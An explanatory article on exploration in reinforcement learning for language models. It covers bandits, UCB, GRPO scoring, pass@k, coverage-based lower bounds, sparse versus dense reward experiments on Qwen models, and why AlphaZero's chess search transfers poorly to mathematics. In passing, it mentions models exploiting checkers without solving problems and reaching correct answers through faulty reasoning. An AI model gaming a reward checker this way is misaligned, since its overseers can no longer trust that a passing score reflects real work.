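# Reinforcement learning and exploration: why large search spaces limit it, and whether training narrows what a model tries

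## How reinforcement learning chooses between trying new things and repeating what works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers use it to steer robots and to choose which news stories a website shows. DeepMind's program AlphaZero used it to learn chess by playing against itself. It is also now a standard method for making language models better at mathematics and programming.

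A reinforcement learner collects its own data, unlike a system trained on a fixed set of examples. It learns how good an action is only by taking it, so if it never takes the best action, its data won't show that the action is best. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for open-ended problems such as general mathematics, where the possible attempts are practically endless and very few succeed.

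In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action. The reward is the number the learner receives for its actions. A rollout is one complete attempt drawn from the policy during training.

### Two buttons

Suppose a learner can press either of two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and button B gives the same reward with probability 0.8; otherwise they give nothing. The learner does not know these probabilities, and pressing one button reveals nothing about the other. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine.

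A learner that presses each button once and then always presses the one with the better average so far can get stuck on the worse button. With probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, A gives a reward on its first press and B does not, so A's average starts at 1 and B's at 0. A's average will drift down towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because it includes one success. B's average stays at 0 because the learner never presses B again. The learner therefore loses 0.3 units per press on average. The chance of getting stuck is at least 10%, since other unlucky openings have the same result. For example, both first presses might fail, and the learner might break the tie by pressing A until it gives a reward.

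Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a similar example in which one option always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The greedy learner gets stuck on the worse option a quarter of the time, and its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so more rounds do not help. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, ran the greedy rule 1,000 times on five buttons, one giving a reward with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.4. In 48% of the runs of 100 presses, the greedy learner never pressed the best button in the second half.

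The greedy learner repeats the option that has given the best rewards so far, which is called exploitation. Exploration means choosing an option whose value is still uncertain, and accepting a probable loss now to learn from the result. Every press does a bit of both, and the difficulty is in balancing them.

One crude remedy is to press a random button some small fraction of the time. This does rescue B eventually, but the learner goes on sampling bad options long after it has good evidence that they are bad. A better remedy adds a bonus to the average of any option that the learner has rarely tried. In the version that Foster and Rakhlin analyse, known as the upper confidence bound algorithm or UCB, the learner always presses the button with the highest value of

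average reward so far + √( 2 ln(2T²K/δ) / n )

where T is the planned number of presses, K the number of buttons, δ a small tolerated chance of error and n the number of times the learner has pressed this particular button. The important part is the n in the denominator: the bonus is large for a neglected option and shrinks each time the learner tries it.

With 100,000 presses and δ = 0.05, the bonus is about 7.4/√n. After the unlucky opening, A scores 1 + 7.4 = 8.4 and B scores 0 + 7.4 = 7.4, so the learner presses A again. That second press cuts A's bonus to 5.2 and its total to 6.2 at most, so the learner goes back to B. The bonuses shrink with more presses, and B's higher average reward begins to show in the scores. If the averages come out close to their true values, the learner ends with roughly 520 presses on A and the rest on B, and loses about 160 units. The greedy learner loses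 at least 3,000 units on average over the same run, because it has at least a 10% chance of losing nearly 30,000.

In the five-button simulations, UCB abandoned the best button in 2% of runs. Foster and Rakhlin prove that, with K buttons and T presses, UCB's total shortfall grows no faster than √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, and that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The bound depends on K because the learner has to try every button, which adds very little to the shortfall when there are only two.

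### How a language model learns from its own attempts

A language model is also a policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it and repeats. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the next token as the action and the text so far as the situation in which the model acts. Appending a token has no random outcome, so all the chance comes from the model's draws. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can also treat the whole answer as a single action, because the score usually arrives only when the text is complete. Each prompt is then a bandit problem with one button for every text the model could write.

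For mathematics and code, the score usually comes from an automatic check, and researchers call it a verifiable reward. The check may compare the final answer with a known solution or run the model's code against unit tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists a third kind, which checks only that the output obeys a constraint such as a required format. A proof checker can also provide the reward by accepting or rejecting a formal proof. Most verifiable rewards are sparse, giving 1 for complete success and 0 for anything else. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, for example with points for each correct step.

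Training then runs in a loop. The model samples attempts at a problem, the checker scores them, and an update raises the probability of the successful ones. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied this loop to a base model (the model as it stands before reinforcement learning), with no worked solutions to imitate. At each step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. After 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

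The quantity that this loop tries to maximise is the expected reward,

J = E[ r(x, y) ]

where x is a problem drawn from the training set, y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and r is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if not. The policy gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters, is

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The algorithm samples answers from the current policy, finds the parameter change that would make each answer more probable, and weights that change by the answer's reward. It then updates the parameters using the average of these weighted changes. An answer that the policy never samples contributes nothing to this average, however good it is.

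The two buttons show how this differs from the greedy rule. A simple policy presses B with probability p, which is set by one adjustable parameter through the usual logistic curve. The gradient with respect to that parameter is 0.3 · p(1 − p). This is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so on average the updates push towards B, the better button, and the policy never discards it outright. But the push weakens as B becomes rare, falling from 0.075 at p = 0.5 to about 0.003 at p = 0.01, which is twenty-five times smaller. If an unlucky early run drives p down, further training has little chance of revealing the error, and the correction is weaker when it does.

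Many training schemes subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model, so that the full objective becomes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a reference copy of the model, usually the base model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the trained policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours answers that are improbable under the reference. Clay and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty: it protects the model's fluency and discourages tricks that satisfy the checker without solving the problem. In one sense it restrains exploration, since it penalises moves to unfamiliar answers, but it also preserves variety, since collapsing onto a single answer moves the policy away from the reference too. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity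 in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the penalty as optional. DeepSeek-AI kept it but set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which gave the policy more freedom to move away from the base model.

### The score for each attempt

Raw rewards of 0 and 1 make for noisy updates, and so most methods first subtract some estimate of how well the model was likely to do. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to supply that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

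score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of eight attempts with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The success scores (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each of the seven failures scores (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. The update strongly raises the probability of the successful answer and slightly lowers the probability of each failed one. With four successes, the scores are +1 and −1. With seven, each success scores +0.38 and the one failure scores −2.65. For a success rate p, Mroueh gives the general scores as √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure.

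Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but in practice a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. All eight scores are then zero, and the problem adds nothing to the reward part of the update. The same happens if all eight succeed. *LEEPS* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems, stresses that this wastes computation, because the computer still has to generate every attempt in full.

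The signal becomes weak well before it reaches zero. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives an expected gradient for each problem that includes a factor of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of solving it. The factor is 0.5 for a problem that the model solves half the time, 0.33 at one success in eight and 0.03 at one in a thousand. Some researchers would drop the division by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts have the same result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dropping it gives less weight to problems with many wrong answers and a few right ones, which may be the problems the model can learn most from. In the group above, the lone success would score 0.875 instead of 2.65.

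Mroueh also calculates the policy GRPO would produce if each round of training reached its exact optimum under the drift penalty. The new policy gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by one factor for all correct answers and a smaller factor for all wrong ones. With a starting success rate of one in eight and β = 1, one such round would raise the rate to about 75%. Correct answers keep their proportions to one another, though, and any answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. Real training only approximates this, because it uses small samples and because a change made for one problem alters the model's behaviour on others.

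These formulas have no bonus like the one that helped the learner with two buttons. The objective counts the reward an attempt earns now, but not the information gained from it. A learner that valued information would treat a fresh idea that failed in the last line very differently from a familiar mistake. These formulas give both the same score, which is −0.38 in the group with one success and seven failures, and zero when all eight attempts fail.

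Any exploration here comes from chance. DeepSeek-AI sampled at a temperature of 1, which draws each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it. This is far better than choosing actions uniformly at random, because a model trained on a vast body of text already puts most of its probability on sensible continuations. Clay and colleagues regard this starting point as a main difference from classical reinforcement learning, which often begins with an untrained policy. Still, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) point out in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* that the method can reinforce only what the model samples.

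*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues for more deliberate exploration, and reports that seeking out diverse answers beat plain random sampling for most pairings of model and task. However, the UCB formula can't be applied directly to language models, because it needs a count of how often the learner has tried each option, and almost every long answer a language model writes is new. Any bonus for novelty therefore needs some measure of whether two different texts contain the same idea.

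### Measuring variety and reach

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over its options. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A policy that presses two buttons equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy drops to 0.47 bits if the policy presses one button 90% of the time, to 0.08 bits at 99%, and to zero if it always presses the same button. For language models, researchers usually compute the entropy of the next-token distribution and average it over the text. This average tends to fall during training.

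High entropy doesn't guarantee useful exploration. Clay and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3, an open language model, on 10,000 varied prompts with random numbers in place of real rewards. At around step 400, entropy rose sharply as the model spread its probability over nonsense, and its scores on tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed.

The other common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

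pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 57% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 7.7% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Researchers average this figure over a set of problems, and which of two models scores higher can depend on k. For example, one model might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem one time in ten. The first scores higher at pass@1, 50% to 10%, but at pass@64 it still scores 50% while the second scores 99.9%. Average accuracy alone would not show that the second model can solve twice as many problems. Yue and colleagues therefore chose pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. With enough attempts, it shows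 a model's reasoning boundary, the set of problems the model solves at least once.

Such a boundary is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts, k. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, so they use values such as 128 and 1,024. Even at these values, if the checker looks only at a final number, a model may reach the right one through faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. This is less of a problem for code, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by accident.

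## Why a large search space starves a learner of reward

The first argument against relying on reinforcement learning for open-ended problems is that training can make a success more likely only after the model has found it by chance. When the number of possible attempts is vast, the model may never find one.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a million attempts, and only a complete solution earns reward. The chance that 8,000 attempts contain at least one success is

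1 − (1 − 0.000001)^8000 ≈ 0.008

or 0.8%. The rest of the time the model learns nothing about this problem, and the next 8,000 attempts start from the same one-in-a-million chance. It would take about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance of one success, and about 3 million to have a 95% chance.

DeepSeek-AI's run made 512 attempts at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total. The run spread these attempts over many questions, but even if all of them had gone to this one problem, the model would have found about five successes before any learning took effect.

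Even a model that is good at mathematics can have a very low success rate on problems that take many steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model chooses a workable step half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. With 40 steps, the rate falls to one in a trillion. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time reaches one in a million at about 131 steps. These figures hold if the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the solution. Real models sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which slows the decline, but each step where an error could go uncorrected still lowers the chance of success.

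The reward also carries very little information when successes are this rare. By the entropy formula above, the result of an attempt with an even chance of success carries 1 bit. When the chance is one in a million, the result carries about 0.00002 bits on average, though the model may have written thousands of tokens to get it.

### A lock with ten dials

The number of tries needed to open a combination lock depends heavily on the feedback it gives. Suppose a lock has 10 dials with 10 positions each, which makes 10 billion possible codes. If it gives no feedback until the whole code is right, someone who never repeats a code needs about 5 billion tries on average and at most 10 billion. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, they can set the dials one at a time, which takes at most 10 tries per dial, or 100 in total.

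Both locks have the same number of codes, but the silent lock gives a sparse reward and the clicking lock gives a dense one. Clever exploration helps little with the silent lock, because a wrong code rules out only itself. A bonus for untried options, like the one that helped with the two buttons, would barely narrow the search, because nearly all the codes are untried.

A failed proof may contain a correct lemma that a mathematician would keep. But a proof checker that only accepts or rejects whole proofs gives that attempt a reward of 0, the same as nonsense. Some training methods are designed to give partial credit for such progress.

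Prior knowledge helps too, even when the lock gives no feedback on partly correct codes. Someone who guesses each of the ten dials correctly half the time will hit the full code about once in 1,024 tries. A pretrained language model has this kind of advantage, and theorists have worked out how much search it saves.

### A lower bound on the cost of searching

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separately count how many times the learner has an answer scored for reward, for example by a proof checker, and how many answers it has to sample from a model, which is their measure of computation. The goal is a policy whose expected reward minus the drift penalty is close to the best possible.

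Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient,

C_cov = the largest value, over all prompts x and answers y, of π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where π\* is the best policy under the drift penalty and π_ref is the base model. If the best policy gives a particular proof a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it one in a million, the coefficient is at least 500,000. A large coefficient therefore means low coverage. Roughly, it is the number of answers one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

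In simplified form, the lower bound on the number of sampled answers is

samples needed ≳ min{ C_cov, exp(R_max / β) }

where R_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty. The exponential term is there because a strong penalty makes the task less ambitious. Suppose the base model succeeds once in a million attempts and a success earns 1. With β = 0.1, even the best policy under the penalty succeeds only about 2.2% of the time, and the coverage coefficient is about 21,600. With β = 0.05, the best policy succeeds 99.8% of the time and the coefficient is close to a million. Lowering the penalty allows a much better policy, but finding that policy takes more search.

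The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer. The base model almost always gives a useless answer and very rarely gives the good one. A learner can adjust the model's parameters to favour the good answer, but the right direction is unknown. It can try directions blindly, which takes a number of samples exponential in the number of parameters, or keep sampling from the base model until the good answer appears. Its only other option is to query the reward for at least an eighth of all possible answers.

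This is a worst-case result, since the construction leaves no clues to the hidden answer. A real problem usually resembles others that the model can solve, and training on those may help. The bound also assumes that the learner can access the model only by sampling from it, so it learns an answer's features (a list of numbers describing it) only after the model has produced that answer. The bound would not cover a system that found the key lemma in a library or built a proof with a separate program.

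The policies have a simple form as well. Foster and colleagues mainly study linear softmax policies,

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β )

where φ(x, y) is the list of features and θ gives each feature a weight. Training changes only the weights. This is like training the last layer of a language model and freezing the rest. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that the training of full models behaves in a similar way, but they leave algorithms for more general policies as an open problem. They do expect the lower bounds to be relevant beyond this simple case.

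### What better exploration can save

Deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of reward queries a learner needs. Online DPO, a training method that compares pairs of answers drawn from the current model, explores only by chance. In the worst case, its number of reward queries also grows with the smaller of C_cov and exp(R_max / β). A variant called XPO adds a bonus for exploration. Its number of queries grows only with d²/ε², which does not include coverage, up to a logarithmic factor. The term d is the number of features, and ε is the allowed shortfall from the best policy.

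The learner can make fewer reward queries because answers share features. Once it has checked several answers of one kind, it can predict the reward of another and save its queries for answers that would teach it something new. But it still has to generate those answers before it can recognise them as new, and the lower bound describes how much generation this takes. No one knows how to carry out XPO's optimisation in polynomial time either, even for linear softmax policies.

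How much this helps depends on whether grading attempts or generating them takes more resources. If an expert has to grade each proof by hand, needing fewer grades saves a lot of work. If a program compares a final number with the known answer, nearly all the compute goes into generating attempts, so fewer checks save little.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps both quantities close to their limits. It first draws many pairs of answers from the base model. For each pair, it computes the difference between the two answers' features and obtains rewards only if that difference is unlike those already recorded. The resulting collection, called a spanner, stays small however many pairs the algorithm draws.

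The algorithm then fits a simple model of the reward to this collection. To choose further answers, it draws candidates from the base model and accepts each with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. Where the spanner provides too little evidence for a prediction, the algorithm sets the prediction to zero, so that unsupported predictions can't dominate the search. It then obtains the true rewards of the chosen answers, refits the reward model and repeats the process.

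With this procedure, the number of reward queries does not depend on coverage, but the number of samples grows in proportion to C_cov, multiplied by a polynomial in the other quantities. This is about as good as the lower bound allows. The finished policy uses the same accept-or-reject procedure, so producing one answer can also take around C_cov draws from the base model. If coverage is one in a million, each answer can take around a million draws, even after learning has finished.

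The computation needed can fall much further if the learner explores one step at a time. Foster and colleagues define another coefficient for this case, the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a single step. On the ten-dial lock, if the base model gives each right position a probability of one half, the step coefficient is at most 2, while the whole-code coefficient can be up to 1,024. With 100 dials, the step coefficient is still at most 2, but the whole-code coefficient can reach about 10^30.

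A second algorithm, MTSS, returns to partial answers and works backwards from the last step, where a step can be a single token or something larger, such as a lemma. The work it requires grows with the smaller coefficient, even though it receives rewards only for complete answers. This depends on a strong assumption, that the best policy has the linear softmax form at every step. The features of a partial answer must therefore already indicate in a simple way how promising it is. The silent lock lacks the features MTSS would need to open it, unless someone supplies them.

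### A negative result that lost its assumption

Foster and colleagues also argue that changing the training objective cannot achieve what SpannerSampling does. Their theorem covers methods that request rewards only for answers drawn from policies in the family they are training, which includes any method that repeatedly minimises a loss and samples from the resulting policy, whatever the loss. No such method can both use few reward queries and run in polynomial time, even if the time may grow with exp(1/β). The theorem does not cover SpannerSampling, which filters the base model's answers before requesting rewards.

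The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the training problem. Each possible answer corresponds to one clause of a formula, and the policy's parameters correspond to an assignment of true and false to the variables. Any policy in the family gives almost all its probability to a useless answer unless its parameters satisfy many clauses. Finding a good policy to explore with therefore requires finding a good solution to the puzzle, which is believed to be hard.

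Foster and colleagues assumed the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that the puzzle is hard. According to this hypothesis, even an algorithm that uses random choices needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem to solve 3-SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether a set of constraints, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that takes less than exponential time, with a formal proof in Lean. This refutes the randomized version too, because a deterministic algorithm counts as a randomized one that doesn't use its random choices.

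The theorem as stated therefore rests on a false premise. Its conclusion may still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out for results of this kind. There is a specific reason to think so here, because the proof needs much less than the full hypothesis. It would turn an efficient training method into an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in quasi-polynomial time, which is about 2 to the power of a polynomial in log n. OpenAI's algorithm is far slower, taking roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)). The negative result should therefore hold under the weaker assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in quasi-polynomial time.

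The refutation also doesn't change how long search takes in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm with the best bound is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. The lower bound based on coverage does not depend on the hypothesis, so the refutation does not affect it.

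### Starting chances of 3.5% and 0.5%

Clay and colleagues tested whether coverage matters by changing how often a model produced a target before reinforcement learning began. In their simpler task, the model had to write an exact film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. They prepared three versions of each of four models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They left one version unmodified, fine-tuned another on a mixture in which the target made up a fifth of the examples, and trained the third to avoid the target.

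The sparse reward paid only for the complete quotation, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so a near miss earned almost full marks. These are the results for the unmodified models, with the starting and sparse-reward rates measured over 10,000 samples:

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
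|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then quickly learned the quotation. Clay and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B as having failed entirely under the sparse reward, although it scored 10% in their final test. Model size did not determine the outcome, since the largest model never produced the quotation without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning raised its starting rate to 42.8%, it reached 100%. All four fine-tuned models ended above 92% under the sparse reward, including one that started at only 8%.

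Arithmetic roughly accounts for the different results at success rates of 3.5% and 0.5%. In groups of eight attempts, a model with a 3.52% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in about 25% of groups, and a model with a 0.48% chance would do so in about 4%. The weaker model would still succeed occasionally, so a longer run or larger groups might have let it learn. The threshold is specific to this experiment.

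The other task was a problem from the 2025 AIME. It asks for the number of pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). One factor gives 67 pairs and the other gives 51, but both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this one problem. For the dense reward, a larger language model checked each attempt for five milestones, such as finding the right relation between x and y. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with larger rewards for later steps to encourage further progress. The answer 118 received 0.6 and the correct answer received 1. Attempts that repeated early steps to collect credit were penalized.

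The unmodified model solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts before training, in 10.2% after training with the sparse reward, and in 92.2% after training with the dense reward. The version that had already seen correct answers started at 26.6% and reached about 86% with either reward. Some of the unmodified model's successful attempts combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the reference.

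Starting probability alone can't explain these results. The model was initially slightly more likely to solve the AIME problem than Qwen2-7B was to produce the quotation, yet training with the sparse reward raised the success rate to 10% on the AIME problem and nearly 100% on the quotation. One possible reason is that many different chains of reasoning, some of them faulty, can lead to the correct final number, so rewarding a success does not reinforce one fixed text. Whatever the reason, the model learned slowly even though it found some successes.

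Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model would almost never produce. Their experiments support this for low starting rates, but not for rates near zero. Every model that started at 0.00% finished at 0.00%, with either reward and on both tasks. On the AIME problem, the suppressed model's average dense reward rose to about 0.6, the reward for reaching all five milestones without the correct answer, so the model may have learned nearly the whole solution and stopped at the last step.

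To write the dense reward, Clay and colleagues also had to know the answer, the steps towards it and the most likely mistake, so nobody could write such a reward for an unsolved problem. They tested the model on the same problem they had trained it on. A carelessly written dense reward may also reward the wrong thing. The version of Qwen3-1.7B that had been fine-tuned on the quotation produced an exact copy less often after training with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because a near copy received almost as much reward as the exact text.

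### What more computing power buys

A company can respond to a low success rate by paying for more attempts. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts showing how accuracy rose with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and with the computing power used to think about each problem. Using 100 times as much computing power for thinking raised accuracy on AIME math problems from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for training raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take roughly 10,000 times as much computing power. The chart for o3, the next model, fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as training computing power increased about 10,000-fold.

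Each early GPT generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. By a rough estimate, a thousandfold increase in thinking is worth about as much as one of those steps. If so, an equal gain from reinforcement learning would take about a million times as much compute for that training. The first increases added little to the total because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training compute. By July 2025, a chart from xAI showed its model Grok 4 using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the compute for the whole training run several times.

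These figures don't establish a ceiling. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis, so the slopes are estimates from the images. Counting longer thinking separately from reinforcement learning also understates what training contributed, because the models learned to use the extra time well partly through that training. The slopes come from one company's methods in 2024 and 2025 and would change with a better method or base model. They also describe average scores on problems the models could often solve, so they are weak evidence about problems with a success rate of one in a million.

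### How far pretraining answers the argument

The main objection is that no learner searches the full space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens, but a pretrained model gives almost all of them negligible probability. It writes grammatical sentences, applies familiar theorems and produces programs that run. Many different texts also express the same correct solution, and the chance of producing that solution is the sum of their probabilities.

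This objection holds for many problems. DeepSeek-AI's base model already scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, and at that success rate, about 93% of groups of 16 answers to a problem would include at least one correct answer. Foster and colleagues also cite several studies in which existing models had good coverage of the tasks people wanted them to learn. Their lower bound accounts for the objection because it depends on coverage, not on the number of possible answers.

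So the size of the search space matters only through its effect on how likely the model is to produce a good answer. That probability can be extremely small, as the 20-step example shows, and nobody knows it in advance for an unsolved problem. But training can raise it. Suppose practice on easier problems raises the chance of a workable step from 50% to 70%. The chance of completing 20 steps then rises more than 800-fold, from about one in a million to one in 1,250. A modest gain in general skill can therefore make it feasible for a model to solve a problem it has never solved.

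This works when the difficulty is spread over many ordinary steps, but much less well when one step needs an idea that the model almost never has. Suppose 19 steps each succeed 90% of the time and the last succeeds once in a million. Perfecting all 19 would improve the overall chance only about sevenfold, and the model would still need around a million attempts to find the missing idea. The disagreement is therefore largely about which kind of difficulty hard problems have, and whether practice on other problems makes rare ideas more likely. The size of the search space can't settle it, because reinforcement learning mastered chess, which also has far too many possible games to search.

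## Why chess suits this kind of learning better than general mathematics

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to outplaying Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after only four hours of training. Researchers who tried to copy its method in mathematics have found it much harder, partly because of how AlphaZero searches and partly because of the rules of chess, which make that kind of search possible.

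### How AlphaZero learned

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that combines a neural network with a search procedure. For each position, the network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

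Before each move in a training game, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a line of play through the positions examined so far, which form a branching tree. At every position in the tree, it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, n is the number that chose this move, and c is a constant. When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network estimates its value. The program adds the position to the tree and updates the averages along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. AlphaZero inherited this formula from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program for the board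 game Go.

The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely visited, like the bonus that helped the learner with two buttons. Suppose that c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations from a position. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.20, so its score is 0.20 + 0.5 × 10/81, or 0.26. Move B has a probability of 0.1, two visits and an average value of 0, so its score is 0.1 × 10/3, or 0.33. The next simulation therefore tries B. If the result pulls B's average down to −0.1, B's score falls to 0.15 and the search goes back to A.

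The bonus is proportional to P, so the search would almost never try a move to which the network gave a very low probability. To prevent this, the program adds random noise to the probabilities at the root of the tree, the current position on the board. The noise makes the search more likely to try a few randomly chosen moves. Silver and colleagues adjusted the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

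The program then draws its move in proportion to the number of visits each move received. After the game, it adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted value v with the actual result z. The second compares the network's move probabilities p with π, the share of visits that each move a received in the search. The third penalizes large parameters.

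Training on visit counts is the most important difference from the methods used for language models. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search rates the resulting positions highly and uses 320 of its 800 simulations on that move. The training target for the move is then 40%. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Every position has its own target, even in a game the player lost. GRPO gives one score to a whole answer, so a good step in a failed attempt loses probability along with the mistakes.

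AlphaZero played both sides of every training game with the latest version of its network. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. The finished program then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

### What the rules of chess provide

A chess program can list every legal move. Silver and colleagues gave the network a fixed list of 4,672 possible moves, which covers every way a piece can travel from any square, and set the probability of illegal ones to zero, so the best move is always in the tree. The network may rate it badly, but the exploration bonus and the noise give the search a chance to find it.

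Every chess game also ends. Silver and colleagues stopped games that ran past a maximum length and scored them as draws, so even two players moving at random produced a result within a set number of moves. A typical game lasts 30 to 40 moves, and the longest recorded professional game lasted 269, according to *What Makes Math Problems Hard for Reinforcement Learning* (Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues, 2025).

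That result is informative whichever side wins, because the same game contains examples of both good and bad play. When every attempt in a group fails, a language model learns nothing from them. Self-play has no equivalent, because the two players can't both lose the same game.

Finally, the opponent always has the right strength, because the program plays a copy of itself that improves as it does. Each copy scores half the points on average, so the program never faces a long series of certain defeats or certain wins. Nobody has to collect exercises of increasing difficulty.

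### The same features in mathematics

One can treat a proof as a one-player game. The position is everything established so far, a move is the next step, and the player wins by completing a proof that the checker accepts. The rules are as exact as those of chess, but the game lacks most of chess's other advantages for reinforcement learning.

In general mathematics, the choice of moves has no limit. A step may state a lemma, define a new object or pick a particular number, and no program can list all the possibilities. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts from a supposedly complete list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. The result has a prime factor that is missing from the list. The new number doesn't appear in the theorem, so a program that only rearranged the theorem's statement would not find it. A language model can suggest such steps, but the tree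 then contains only the steps it samples, so the search again depends on whether those samples include the ones the proof needs.

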